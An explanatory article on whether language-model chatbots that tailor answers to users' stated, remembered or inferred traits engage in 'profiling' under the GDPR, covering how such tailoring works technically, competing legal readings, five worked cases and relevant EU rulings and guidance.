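# When Does Conditioning a Language Model on User Traits Amount to Profiling?

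## How a chatbot takes account of who is using it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text to generate replies to prompts. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question can get different answers. Some of the difference is chance, because the software picks words partly at random. Some of it comes from information about the user, such as an age on a settings page, a note from last month's conversation, or a turn of phrase that is more common among teenagers than among pensioners. Changing an answer to suit the user is called personalization, or tailoring.

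The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances or interests. Much of the tailoring a chatbot does involves no apparent evaluation of the user, but some of it closely resembles one. The line is hard to draw, partly because much of the relevant activity happens inside the model, where there may be no written judgement about the user for a lawyer to cite.

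Whether a practice counts as profiling matters legally. According to PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines, the GDPR allows profiling but gives people a qualified right to know about it and a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The right to object in Article 21, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) retains, also expressly covers profiling, for instance when the processing is based on a public task or someone's legitimate interests.

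Users expect ordinary tailoring, and companies advertise it. OpenAI's user guide *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests telling the chatbot about one's role, with "I'm a finance manager" as an example. A user who types that will not be surprised when the next answer leaves out the definition of a balance sheet. A reading of "profiling" broad enough to include this would attach legal duties to tailoring the user requested. A very narrow reading would let a company guess at a customer's income or health without those duties, as long as it used the guess only in conversation.

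### From context to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which one can write as

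P(answer | message, context)

and read as "the probability of this answer, given the message and the context". The message is what the user has just typed. The context is everything else in the model's input: the company's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any notes or documents that the software has put there.

Conditioning on a fact means making the output depend on it. If the context includes the line "the user is 58", the model may compute different probabilities than it would without that line, and the answer is then conditioned on age. The probabilities may hardly change if the question is about, say, the boiling point of water. The input has no separate place for facts about the user. "I'm 58", the word "pension" and a line of poetry all reach the model as tokens, and any of them can change the probabilities.

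Between input and output, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list in layer after layer, mixing in information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers with access to the model can record them. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did so at the last token of a request for film recommendations. They ran the request once after a conversation with hints about the user's race, gender or age, and once after a matched conversation without the hints, and subtracted:

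ΔA = A(cued) − A(neutral)

The difference is a list of numbers that captures what the hints changed at that point in the computation. The list has no label such as "older woman".

### The channels

Information about a user can affect P(answer | message, context) in several ways. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes most of them. The simplest is a trait the user states in a message. In the brief's example, someone who asks about restaurants and mentions living in Wicker Park, a neighbourhood of Chicago, gets restaurants nearby. A stated trait normally stays available for the rest of the conversation, because the software sends earlier messages back to the model with each new one, in full or in summary.

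A user writes custom instructions once, in the settings, and OpenAI applies them to every new conversation until the user changes them. Sampson and Bogen group them with system prompts, the text that accompanies every message without the user retyping it.

A service may also hold account data such as a user's date of birth, sex, location and preferred language, and may add it to prompts without the user seeing. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized models, includes templates for such system prompts. One template has slots for the user's demographic information and preferences, adds a summary of past conversations, and ends by telling the model to reply "without mentioning anything about the user description". This is a research template, not evidence of what any company's product does, but it shows how one line of text can let a stated trait shape an answer without the answer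 revealing it.

A chatbot's memory consists of notes or summaries that it keeps about a user and rereads in later conversations. These also reach the model through its context. OpenAI tells users that relevant information from past conversations may be added to new ones. Its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources, depending on plan and region. Sampson and Bogen describe another variant, which they call user modeling, in which a separate AI model condenses a person's behaviour into a profile and the software supplies that profile alongside the prompt. They warn that it can be difficult to find out which characteristics such a profile has captured.

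Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training and used to produce every later answer. In the formula, a trait introduced this way alters P itself and no longer appears to the right of the bar, so the user has no line of text to read or delete. Sampson and Bogen find that developers mostly fine-tune for a field or a segment of users, though they consider it conceivable for a single account.

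The last channel requires no product feature, because spelling, slang, topic, a first name or the sound of a voice can all hint at who is speaking. Yan and colleagues give examples of a user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, writes "no cap", or asks about playground games. Each cue is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with a trait without stating it. A voice also suggests an age and a gender, whatever the words are. A trait that the system guesses from such cues is an inferred trait. When an inferred trait changes the answer although nobody stated it or asked the model to use it, researchers call this implicit personalization.

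A model can easily mix the traits it is given about a user with traits it infers. If told that someone is 58, it may give an answer that assumes poor eyesight or a fear of computers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, calls adjustments based on the model's own inferences "second-order personalising". Its experiments tried to prevent these adjustments by instructing the model to use the supplied information and not to speculate further.

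### Encoded, inferred, used, stored

When people say that a chatbot "knows" a user's age, they can mean at least four things. The trait may be encoded, so that someone with access to the model's activations could recover it. The system may have inferred the trait, meaning it arrived at a guess. The trait may be used, so that the answer would have been different without it. And it may be stored after the conversation ends. Much confusion about profiling comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.

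Researchers can train simple classifiers, called probes, to read a user's age or education from a language model's activations. This kind of information is called a latent user model. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that plain statistics of the user's wording, computed without a language model, predict the same attributes almost as well as published probes do. High accuracy may therefore mean only that the activations encode the user's wording, which they must for the model to answer at all. It remains unclear whether the model has also inferred anything about the user.

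A chatbot sometimes states what it has inferred about a user. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user writes about going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, then asks for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about themselves, and the model fills in "Male". The researchers designed the task so that the model had to give an explicit answer, so the example shows inference clearly but is a poor guide to how often models infer gender unprompted.

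A model may also be able to infer a trait yet make little use of it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun et al., 2026) tested eight models that take speech as input, using synthetic voices. When asked to classify speakers, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88.1% of the elderly ones. Yet when it had to choose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of an elderly speaker's words, it chose the stereotype 53.1% of the time, close to an even split. With the speaker's age written into the prompt, the figure rose to 85.3%. Voxtral was also close to even on voice alone, at 48.8%, but this was because it recognised only 13.4% of the elderly speakers. An even split can therefore come from a model that does not act on a trait or from one that fails to detect it. Classification was a separate task, though, so the result shows that Qwen3-Omni can usually infer old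 age when asked, but not whether it did so while choosing a continuation.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar gap with traits stated in plain text. The study gave Mistral-7B descriptions of American demographic groups and had it predict their answers to opinion surveys. The arrangement of the groups in the model's internal representations partly matched their real differences of opinion, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their total error. This shows that a model can encode a trait in some detail and barely use it, though these were simulated survey respondents and the results might differ for a chatbot's own users.

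Yan and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that each of the four steps depends on the one before it. The hints changed the model's activations, and the changed activations went along with different film recommendations, but Yan and colleagues do not claim that the model first worked out who the user was. A mention of Kwanzaa might shift the recommendations towards Black cinema through the topic alone. If so, the answer changes along demographic lines without the model inferring anything about the user, and a legal test that looks for an "evaluation" of the user is hard to apply.

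Using information about a user is separate from storing it. In a ChatGPT temporary chat, the model can use what the user says, and existing memories if the user allows it, but the system creates no new memories. Information can also stay stored while the model refers to it less. A user can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered detail, which OpenAI says reduces future references to it without deleting the original source.

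### Some legal vocabulary

Article 4 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Chapter I* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), defines the basic terms. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual, called the data subject. Processing is almost any operation on such data, from collection through use to erasure. The controller is the body that determines why and how the data are processed. For a consumer chatbot, this will usually be the company that offers it. A controller needs a legal basis, and *Process personal data lawfully*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a public task, somebody's vital interests, and the controller's legitimate interests. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, but allows exceptions.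 *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training module on EU law, points out that a false statement about an identifiable person can still be personal data. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

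### Five cases

A 58-year-old nurse who lives in the European Union might ask a chatbot how to invest her savings. The chatbot could handle her question in five ways.

- Case 1. She writes that she is 58 and asks for advice suitable for her age. The answer takes account of the years she has left before retirement. The system relies on a trait that she stated and asked it to use.
- Case 2. She states nothing about herself, but her wording suggests her age and sex, and the answer comes out more cautious than it would have for somebody who wrote like a young man. She has no way to notice, because she never sees the other answer. Financial advice is a real setting for this worry: Yan and colleagues cite an audit by Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav of how implied gender affects it.
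- Case 3. After the conversation the system saves a note, "near retirement, anxious about money". Some weeks later she asks about buying a car, and the note steers the reply towards cheap models. She may never have written that she was anxious.
- Case 4. The same note selects the advertisements she gets. The EDPB has a comparable example, in which a streaming service first collects data to suggest things to watch and later decides to share them with third parties for targeted advertising. The EDPB treats the advertising as a new purpose.
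- Case 5. A company uses an estimate about her, such as how likely she is to repay a loan, to decide whether she gets a service, and no human being reviews the result. The European Commission, in *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, uses the refusal of an online credit application to illustrate an automated decision that significantly affects a person.

The cases are numbered by how far the information travels from the question she asked, not by how much harm they do. She might object much more to a shift in case 2 that she never finds out about than to a note she can open and delete.

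## What the GDPR means by profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. It lists examples of aspects that might be analysed or predicted: work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location and movements. The words "in particular" introduce these examples, so the list is not exhaustive. Age, sex and ethnicity are not on it, but nothing in the wording excludes them.

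The fullest official interpretation of the definition is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was an advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB, which replaced it in 2018, endorsed the guidelines, so regulators give them weight, but they do not bind courts. The Working Party divides the definition into three elements: the processing must be automated, it must be carried out on personal data, and its objective must be to evaluate personal aspects of a person.

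### Automated processing of personal data

A chatbot clearly meets the requirement that processing be automated. The processing need not be fully automated, because Article 4(4) covers "any form of" automated processing, while Article 22, on automated decisions, uses the word "solely". The Working Party concludes that human involvement does not necessarily take an activity outside the definition of profiling. If a bank's software scores a mortgage applicant and an employee then weighs the score, the scoring is still profiling. The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing adds in *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* (2026) that a purely manual review of someone's records is not profiling.

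A conversation in a signed-in account is personal data, since the company can link it to the account holder. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account may not be identifiable, although what people type often identifies them. The data may also concern a third person. If the nurse from the five cases asks for advice on behalf of her brother, who has never used the service, and the chatbot guesses that he is bad with money, any evaluation is of him. Aggregate statistics are not personal data, as Helbing notes, so long as nobody can trace them back to individuals. For example, a company that counts how many of its users ask about pensions is not profiling any of them.

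### The word "evaluate"

The third element causes most of the difficulty. The Working Party comments on it only briefly, writing that the word "evaluating" "suggests that profiling involves some form of assessment or judgement about a ...". This wording is tentative, and the guidelines do not define assessment. *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*, on the EDPB's website, is no more precise. It describes profiling as automated analysis of personal data "to assess personal aspects", which only replaces "evaluate" with "assess".

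The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, can guide interpretation but cannot create duties. Recitals 24 and 72 both bear on the definition of profiling. Recital 24 concerns companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it. It treats tracking people online as monitoring, including when a company might later profile them. It also gives two typical reasons for profiling people, which are to make decisions about them or to analyse or predict their preferences, behaviour and attitudes. So a company can profile people without deciding anything about them. Recital 72 puts profiling under the GDPR's ordinary rules, including the need for a legal basis.

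Recital 71 of the GDPR repeats most of the definition, but it refers to automated processing "evaluating the personal aspects" of someone, where Article 4(4) refers to using data to evaluate them. One could argue from the recital that processing counts as profiling if it has that effect, whatever its purpose. But Article 4(4)'s phrase "use of personal data to evaluate" most naturally describes a purpose, and the equally authentic German version removes most of the doubt with "um ... zu bewerten", meaning "in order to evaluate". Where a recital and an article differ, the article prevails.

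In 2010 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on profiling. The Working Party observes that the recommendation leaves out processing that involves no inference, and that the GDPR's definition is not identical. Under the GDPR's wording, then, analysing known facts about someone can be profiling even if nobody infers anything new. The recommendation also describes three stages that profiling may have: collecting data, analysing it automatically to find correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. The Working Party adopts this description and expects controllers to comply with the GDPR at every stage.

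A language model fits that scheme loosely. Its developers collect text and train the model on it, and the model picks up correlations between ways of writing and kinds of people. When a stranger later sends it a message, those correlations affect the reply. This resembles the Working Party's general account of profiling as inferring something about an individual from others who seem statistically similar. But the purpose of the last stage in the recommendation is to identify characteristics of the person, and a model may apply a correlation without identifying any.

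The GDPR's drafting history is weak evidence against a very broad view of what counts as profiling. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the profiling provisions were hotly contested, and lawmakers adopted narrower restrictions than originally proposed. The evidence is weak because lawmakers can narrow the restrictions on profiling without narrowing the definition.

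### Examples in the guidelines

The Working Party's examples are more informative than its explanation of the word "profiling". In the example closest to chatbots, it writes that classifying people by known characteristics such as age, sex or height "does not necessarily lead to profiling", and that whether it does depends on the purpose. For example, a business might group its customers by age or gender to get a statistical overview of them.

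The example does not apply directly to the nurse who gives her age and asks for suitable advice. The business in it draws no conclusion about any individual customer, whereas the chatbot classifies one person in order to treat that person differently. The example establishes that purpose matters and that a known trait is not enough for profiling, but not that tailoring to a known trait is always exempt. It also does not support classification by guessed traits, since it only covers known ones.

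According to the Working Party, an authority that fines drivers purely on speed camera evidence is making automated decisions that do not necessarily involve profiling. It becomes profiling if the authority monitors a driver's habits over time and sets the fine by assessing, for instance, earlier offences. In the first case, the fine depends entirely on personal data, but nobody has evaluated the driver, so depending on personal data is not enough to make a decision profiling.

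In another of the Working Party's examples, an app uses people's location to show them nearby restaurants. The company also uses the location data to build a profile of their food preferences and lifestyle, and sends them advertisements for pizza delivery because they tend to get home late. The Working Party gives this example to illustrate a change of purpose, but it also uses the word "profile" only for the second use, even though both uses tailor what people see to where they are.

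A profile can contain very little information. A data broker profiles people when it places them in categories according to their interests. The Working Party describes women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 who are likely to be interested in fashion as "a simple demographic profile". Sex, age, location and a guessed interest are enough, at least when a company uses them to choose advertisements.

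### The argument that all tailoring is profiling

Someone who thinks that every chatbot that adapts to its user's traits is profiling can argue like this:

1. What a user writes to a chatbot is personal data about that user.
2. The chatbot processes it automatically.
3. The answer depends on a personal aspect that the system has predicted from it, such as the user's age or wealth.
4. Making an answer depend on a predicted personal aspect is using personal data to evaluate that aspect.

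If all four premises are true, the chatbot profiles its user. Premise 1 holds for most conversations, with the exceptions above, and nobody disputes premise 2.

Premise 3 is true of some answers and false of others. The nurse in case 1 gives her age, so the system doesn't need to predict it. Deleting "predicted" could repair the argument, since the GDPR does not require an inference. The film recommendations that Yan and colleagues studied are harder to fit, because a mention of Kwanzaa may change them through the topic alone. But Article 4(4) lists preferences and interests, so a defender of the argument can say that the system has predicted an interest in Black cinema. That reading makes premise 3 true of almost any answer, because developers train chatbots to give replies that people rate highly, and in a loose sense every reply involves a prediction of what this user would like to read.

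The argument then depends entirely on premise 4, which cannot support it. Suppose the nurse writes in Dutch and the chatbot replies in Dutch. Language is a good proxy for nationality, and the reply depends completely on the language she used, but hardly anyone would call this an evaluation of her national origin. Similarly, a chatbot that answers a message full of slang in a relaxed tone may be imitating the message's style without estimating the writer's age.

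A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let x be the user's message and y the answer, and ignore the random element in how chatbots choose words. One kind of system works in two steps. It estimates a trait from the message and then writes the answer using both:

t = h(x)

y = g(x, t)

Substituting the first line into the second gives y = g(x, h(x)), which is a function of x. Another system could compute the same function, y = f(x), without estimating a trait. The two systems would give identical answers to every message, although only the first predicts anything about the user. A matched-pair test, which changes only the cue to a trait and compares the answers, can therefore prove that the cue matters, but not that the system predicted the trait.

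The defender's best response is that Article 4(4) treats prediction as a form of evaluation, since evaluating is "in particular to analyse or predict". If the system has predicted that the nurse is over fifty and nervous about money, it has evaluated her, and the changed answer is merely how the evaluation reaches her. This is a good point, but in making it the defender concedes that the prediction is the evaluation and the dependence is only evidence of it. The argument then works only if "predicted" in premise 3 is read strictly, because premise 4 is implausible on a loose reading. The strict reading gives premise 4 a fair case, but it doesn't fit almost any answer the way the loose one does, so somebody has to show that a prediction took place.

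So the general argument fails. A narrower version could still succeed for particular systems, depending on what "evaluate" requires.

### Three readings

Under an *influence* reading, a system profiles its user whenever a predicted trait affects what the user gets. Under an *aim* reading, the controller must be trying to assess the person. Under a *verdict* reading, the system must produce an identifiable assessment, such as a score, label or written note.

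The influence reading has some support in the EU's rules for online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling as the GDPR defines it. In a factsheet, the EDPB (2025) explained that this version "should not track individuals' behaviours or personal data". If recommendations are free of profiling only when they ignore personal data, then letting any personal data affect a recommendation seems to count as profiling. But a factsheet is simplified, and the EDPB's longer text suggests otherwise. MHC's *The interplay between the GDPR and DSA*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, reports that the EDPB listed "evaluation or scoring or profiling" as one of several risks that recommender systems using personal data may carry. It would be odd to list profiling as a risk if all such systems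 profiled people by definition.

The strongest objection to the influence reading is that it makes the word "evaluate" redundant. Lawmakers could have covered every use of a trait that changes how someone is treated, but the speed camera example shows that regulators do not think they did. Supporters can answer that a wide definition does little harm because profiling is legal, and that a user who receives worse advice because of her sex is just as badly off if the company did not intend it. That is a reasonable argument for the policy, but it does not change what the GDPR's definition means. It also overlooks that users will soon ignore a warning about profiling if a company must give one with every reply.

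The aim reading is closer to the text, which uses the phrase "to evaluate". It is also supported by the Working Party's statement that the objective must be to evaluate, and by the example of the statistical overview, which is not profiling because its purpose is not to assess individuals. Helbing similarly holds that the decisive question is whether the processing aims to obtain insights into personal characteristics. The aim reading also fits the structure of the GDPR, which defines the controller as whoever decides the purposes of processing.

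Critics can object that a company will always describe its aim as being helpful. *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a related 2023 ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the controller set out to obtain sensitive information. It might seem strange for a company's aims to decide whether it is profiling when they are irrelevant to that ban.

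There are two answers to this. First, the ban in Article 9 mentions no purpose, whereas the definition of profiling includes one. Second, a company's aim may differ from what it says, and regulators can look at the design. If the hidden instructions tell a model to estimate the user's wealth, or a memory system has a field for attitudes to money, the company is trying to assess people, even if it does so to be helpful. Intermediate aims count too, as in Helbing's own example of evaluating preferences, a recommendation algorithm that uses clicks and purchases, although the shop's ultimate aim is to sell things.

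The aim reading is weakest when a company knows about an effect that it did not design. Suppose a company's tests show that its model gives more cautious investment advice to people who write like women, and the company changes nothing. In ordinary language, tolerating a side effect is different from aiming at it, so the aim reading would not count this as profiling. A regulator might well want to act anyway, but would probably do better to rely on the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair than to stretch the definition of profiling.

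The verdict reading is appealing because it fits the clearest cases. Helbing reports that in December 2023 the Court of Justice classified the scoring done by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, as profiling. SCHUFA's score was an explicit number, the probability that someone would pay their debts. Data brokers' segments are similarly explicit. Several rights also seem to depend on an explicit result like these, because a person cannot ask to see or correct a profile that does not exist in any readable form.

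Article 4(4) does not require a record, however. Under the verdict reading, a company could avoid being found to profile by leaving its assessment in model activations that nobody reads, while achieving the same results as a competitor that writes its assessments down. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that the Council's draft guidelines of August 2026 warn against assuming that a model processes no personal data because its inputs and outputs contain none. That warning concerns whether processing occurs, not whether it evaluates anyone, but the same reasoning applies. Defenders of the verdict reading can reply that nobody can regulate an assessment that nobody can locate. This difficulty of proof explains why scores and notes are easy cases, but it doesn't show that they are the only cases of profiling.

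The readings can't simply be ranked from narrowest to widest, because they cover different cases. If a chatbot saves a note about a user's moods that never affects an answer, the verdict reading covers this but the influence reading does not. A company that tries to infer its users' income and fails would still have the aim that the aim reading requires. On balance, the aim reading fits the text and the official examples best, with aims judged from a system's design and operation. Under this reading, a stored verdict is good evidence of an aim to assess, but it isn't required. The Court of Justice could take a different view, and it tends to read the GDPR's protective terms broadly.

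### The readings applied to the five cases

| Case | Influence | Aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated age, used on request | No, unless the model adds guesses | Usually no | Usually no |
| 2. Unnoticed inference from wording | Yes, if a predicted trait caused the difference | No, unless the design calls for inferring traits | No |
| 3. Saved note steers a later answer | Yes | Probably | Yes |
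| 4. Note selects advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Estimate decides access to a service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether Case 1 counts as profiling depends on what the nurse asks. If she wants to know which investments suit a 58-year-old, the chatbot can answer from her age and general knowledge. If she lists her salary, debts and savings and asks how much risk she can afford, a proper answer assesses her economic situation, which is on the list in Article 4(4). The definition has no exception for evaluations that people request. Her request matters later, when the company has to show a legal basis for the processing and when anyone asks whether it was fair or surprising.

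The readings differ most clearly on case 2, where the facts are also hardest to establish. Under the influence reading, someone must show that a predicted trait, and not just a turn of phrase, made the advice more cautious. Under the aim reading, the same shift would ordinarily be an unintended bias in the product, not profiling, though it might still be unlawful under the principle of fairness or discrimination law.

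In case 3, the words "anxious about money" are a judgement about the nurse's state of mind. The only doubt under the aim reading is whether the company wants assessments of its users or just a convenient record of what they said. A memory feature that mostly stores statements such as "has two children" suggests a record, while one that summarises personality and attitudes suggests assessment. The difference should be visible in the instructions that tell the software what to save. Use of the speed camera became profiling once the authority monitored a driver over a period, and a memory feature similarly keeps information about a user across conversations.

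### What courts and regulators have decided about chatbots

As of early December 2026, no court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether ordinary chatbot tailoring is profiling, and the EDPB does not appear to have issued guidance on the question. Several decisions have involved closely related issues but were decided on other grounds.

The nearest judgment is one from the Cologne Regional Court of 17 September 2026, which Pfitzer describes. Germany's federation of consumer organisations had sued Snap over My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. A notice told users that the company could use what they typed to personalise their experience, including advertisements. Snap argued that the advertising was only contextual, meaning that it matched advertisements to the conversation and not to the person. The same distinction applies between replying in Dutch and guessing a user's nationality,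 since only the guess is about the person.

The court ruled for the consumer federation without needing that distinction. Snap itself said it used the text of users' queries to decide whether to show an advertisement and which one, and this was processing for advertising. Snap had no valid consent to process the sensitive things users were likely to tell the chatbot. The court found no legal basis for the processing even apart from sensitive data. The ruling leaves open whether choosing an advertisement based on a message evaluates the person who wrote it. Two weeks later, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), warned about the risks of personalised advertising in chatbots.

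On 17 November 2026 Belgium's data protection authority, the APD, announced a decision against an app that lets people create custom chatbots. The APD accepted that the company could train its model on ordinary conversations, partly because users can reasonably expect this, but ordered the company to bring its handling of sensitive data into line with the GDPR within four months. The announcement does not mention profiling. On 4 December Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies, published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The statement contains less about tailoring than its title suggests. It deals with the use of personal data to train models, and the regulator says it will go on assessing other issues that AI agents and personalised tools raise.

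The Council of Europe's draft guidelines address chatbots more directly. According to Rijo, they identify a risk of "cross-context profiling" when a company connects a model to outside data sources, and they discuss memory functions that keep conversations indefinitely. The committee responsible planned to adopt them in November 2026. The guidelines interpret the Council's data protection treaty, not the GDPR, and state that they create no new obligations.

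The closest analogy in EU law is still the recommender system. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September, platforms should present profiling and non-profiling options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. They should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiling option is active. For a chatbot, this would mean that when a user switches off personalization, the company has to stop building a profile as well as stop using it in answers. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot has to use the user's own words to write each answer, while a recommender can fall back on showing everyone the same items in a common order, such as newest first.

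### What follows when processing is profiling

The GDPR allows a controller to profile people if it has a legal basis and respects the general principles, such as fairness, accuracy and keeping no more data than necessary. The stricter rules in Article 22 apply only when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

Companies often rely on their contract with the user as the legal basis for profiling, but the Working Party reads this basis narrowly. An online shop needs a customer's card details and address to fulfil an order, but it does not need a profile of the customer's tastes, even if the small print mentions one. A chatbot company has a better argument for relying on the contract if the user signed up for a personalised assistant than if she only wanted her questions answered.

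Otherwise the company may rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the user's interests. The Working Party considers how detailed and comprehensive the profile is, its effects, and the safeguards in place. Building a detailed picture of one individual is a serious intrusion, much more so than placing someone among "people with an interest in English literature". Recital 47, in the official text on EUR-Lex, adds the user's reasonable expectations to these factors. The nurse can expect the chatbot to use the age she has just given, but she is less likely to expect it to bring up her worries about money when she asks about cars. Recital 38 calls for specific protection when companies use children's data to create "personality or user profiles".

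The company must tell people that it is profiling them and what the consequences are. When the profiling leads to no significant automated decision, this duty comes from the general requirement of transparency, which recital 60 spells out, and not from an article that mentions such profiling by name. The nurse would hardly learn from a sentence in a privacy policy about "improving your experience" that the chatbot keeps notes on her attitude to money.

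Under Article 15, people can ask for the data that went into a profile, the profile itself, and the segments the company has placed them in. This right is broader than the right to take one's data to another service, which covers data the person provided or the company observed, but not the profile. The GDPR gives trade secrets some protection, but the Working Party does not accept them as an excuse for refusing to provide information.

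Correcting a profile is more complicated, because a prediction can be sound and still turn out wrong. In an example from the guidelines, a doctor's computer system places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. If the patient never falls ill, that would not make the profile inaccurate, since it states only a likelihood. He can still have a supplementary statement added, perhaps with the results of a better test. The nurse could also dispute "anxious about money", and her case would be stronger than his, because the note presents a guess as a fact.

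Under Article 21, a person can object to profiling when the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation. The company then has to stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the company relies on consent, the person can withdraw it instead. A person can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the company must stop.

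Article 35 requires an impact assessment, a documented analysis of risks and safeguards, before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Profiling alone does not trigger this requirement, but systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects always does. Case 5 could qualify if the company routinely scores its customers. Whether a chatbot that tailors its answers needs an assessment would depend on factors such as how many people use it, whether children are among them, and how much sensitive information users reveal.

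Most of these duties apply to any processing of personal data. The nurse can demand a copy of her conversations and of any saved note even if no profiling has taken place. Classifying the activity as profiling adds a duty to tell her about it, triggers the DSA's restrictions on platforms the act covers, and makes it harder for the company to argue that the processing is routine. In case 2, the classification would add little else. If she asked for her profile, the company could send her messages and the answers she received, and might truthfully say it holds nothing more.

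## When an inferred trait is personal or sensitive data

Suppose the nurse in case 2 asks the company for everything it holds about her, and it sends her messages and the chatbot's answers to her. If the guess about her age and sex was personal data too, that reply is incomplete. If the guess also counts as sensitive data, the company will normally need her explicit consent.

### Opinions and assessments

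Personal data must relate to a person, and a guess about someone does so less obviously than a date of birth. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a narrow view in 2014 in *YS and Others*, case C-141/12. Three applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked for the internal "minute" behind the decision on their case, which contained facts about them and a legal analysis. The Court ruled that facts such as name, ethnicity and religion were personal data but the analysis was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The Court also reasoned that the right of access exists to let people check data about themselves and have mistakes corrected, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

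A chatbot company could try to rely on this by describing its cautious investment advice as general knowledge applied to the nurse's facts, much as the minute applied asylum law to the facts of a case. The comparison has some force for the advice but very little for the guess behind it, because "probably a woman over fifty" is a claim about the nurse that she can immediately check.

The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) is also much more favourable to the nurse. Nowak, a trainee accountant, asked for his marked exam script, and the examining body refused. The Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, as long as the information is linked to the person by its content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments met all three tests because they expressed a view of Nowak's competence, were meant to record an evaluation, and could affect whether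 he entered the profession. By that standard, a note that the nurse is anxious about money is an assessment of her, and the fact that software made it seems irrelevant.

The two judgments are hard to reconcile. In *YS* the Court used the purpose of the access right to limit what counts as personal data, but in *Nowak* it held that this classification can't depend on the rights of access and correction that follow from it. The Court cited *YS* only as a contrast and did not overrule it, so the exclusion still applies, but probably only to material that closely resembles legal analysis.

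In a comment on *YS*, Korff (2014) quotes an older test from the Article 29 Working Party, under which data relate to a person if someone uses them "to determine or influence the way in which that person is treated or evaluated". Influencing how someone is treated is enough for this test, though probably not for profiling. A guess about the nurse that changes the answers she gets can therefore be personal data even if nobody has evaluated her in the sense of Article 4(4).

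### Guesses that are wrong, unwritten or gone in a second

A wrong guess is still personal data, and *Nowak* partly explains when a person can have it corrected. Accuracy depends on why the controller has the data. An exam candidate can't correct his wrong answers, because they show what he knew on the day. He can complain if the examiners mixed up two scripts, or if the comments don't accurately record what the examiner thought. If a chatbot company stores "aged about 30" for the 58-year-old nurse and uses it to decide how long she can leave her savings invested, the entry is inaccurate for that purpose and she can have it changed. The same entry would be accurate in a log of the model's mistakes, because the log records what the model guessed.

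A guess that nobody writes down exists, if at all, in the model's activations. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that how information is encoded has no bearing on whether it is personal data. A JPEG or MP3 file can contain personal data even though nobody can read the file directly. Their paper concerns training data that a model retains in its weights, and the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark disagree with them about that data, holding that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights. The Danish authority compares the result to a statistical report.

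The authorities' argument is much weaker for activations. A model's weights are produced from text by enormous numbers of people, whereas the activations in the nurse's conversation come from running those weights on her words. They are at the very least a transformed copy of her message, which was already personal data. It is harder to say whether they also contain a separate item of information, "over fifty", but either way the company must keep the computation secure and have a legal basis for it.

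An activation's short life doesn't exempt the company either, because the GDPR's definition of processing sets no minimum duration. The wording of the law implies that an activation computed from an identifiable user's message is personal data for as long as it exists. No court appears to have decided the point.

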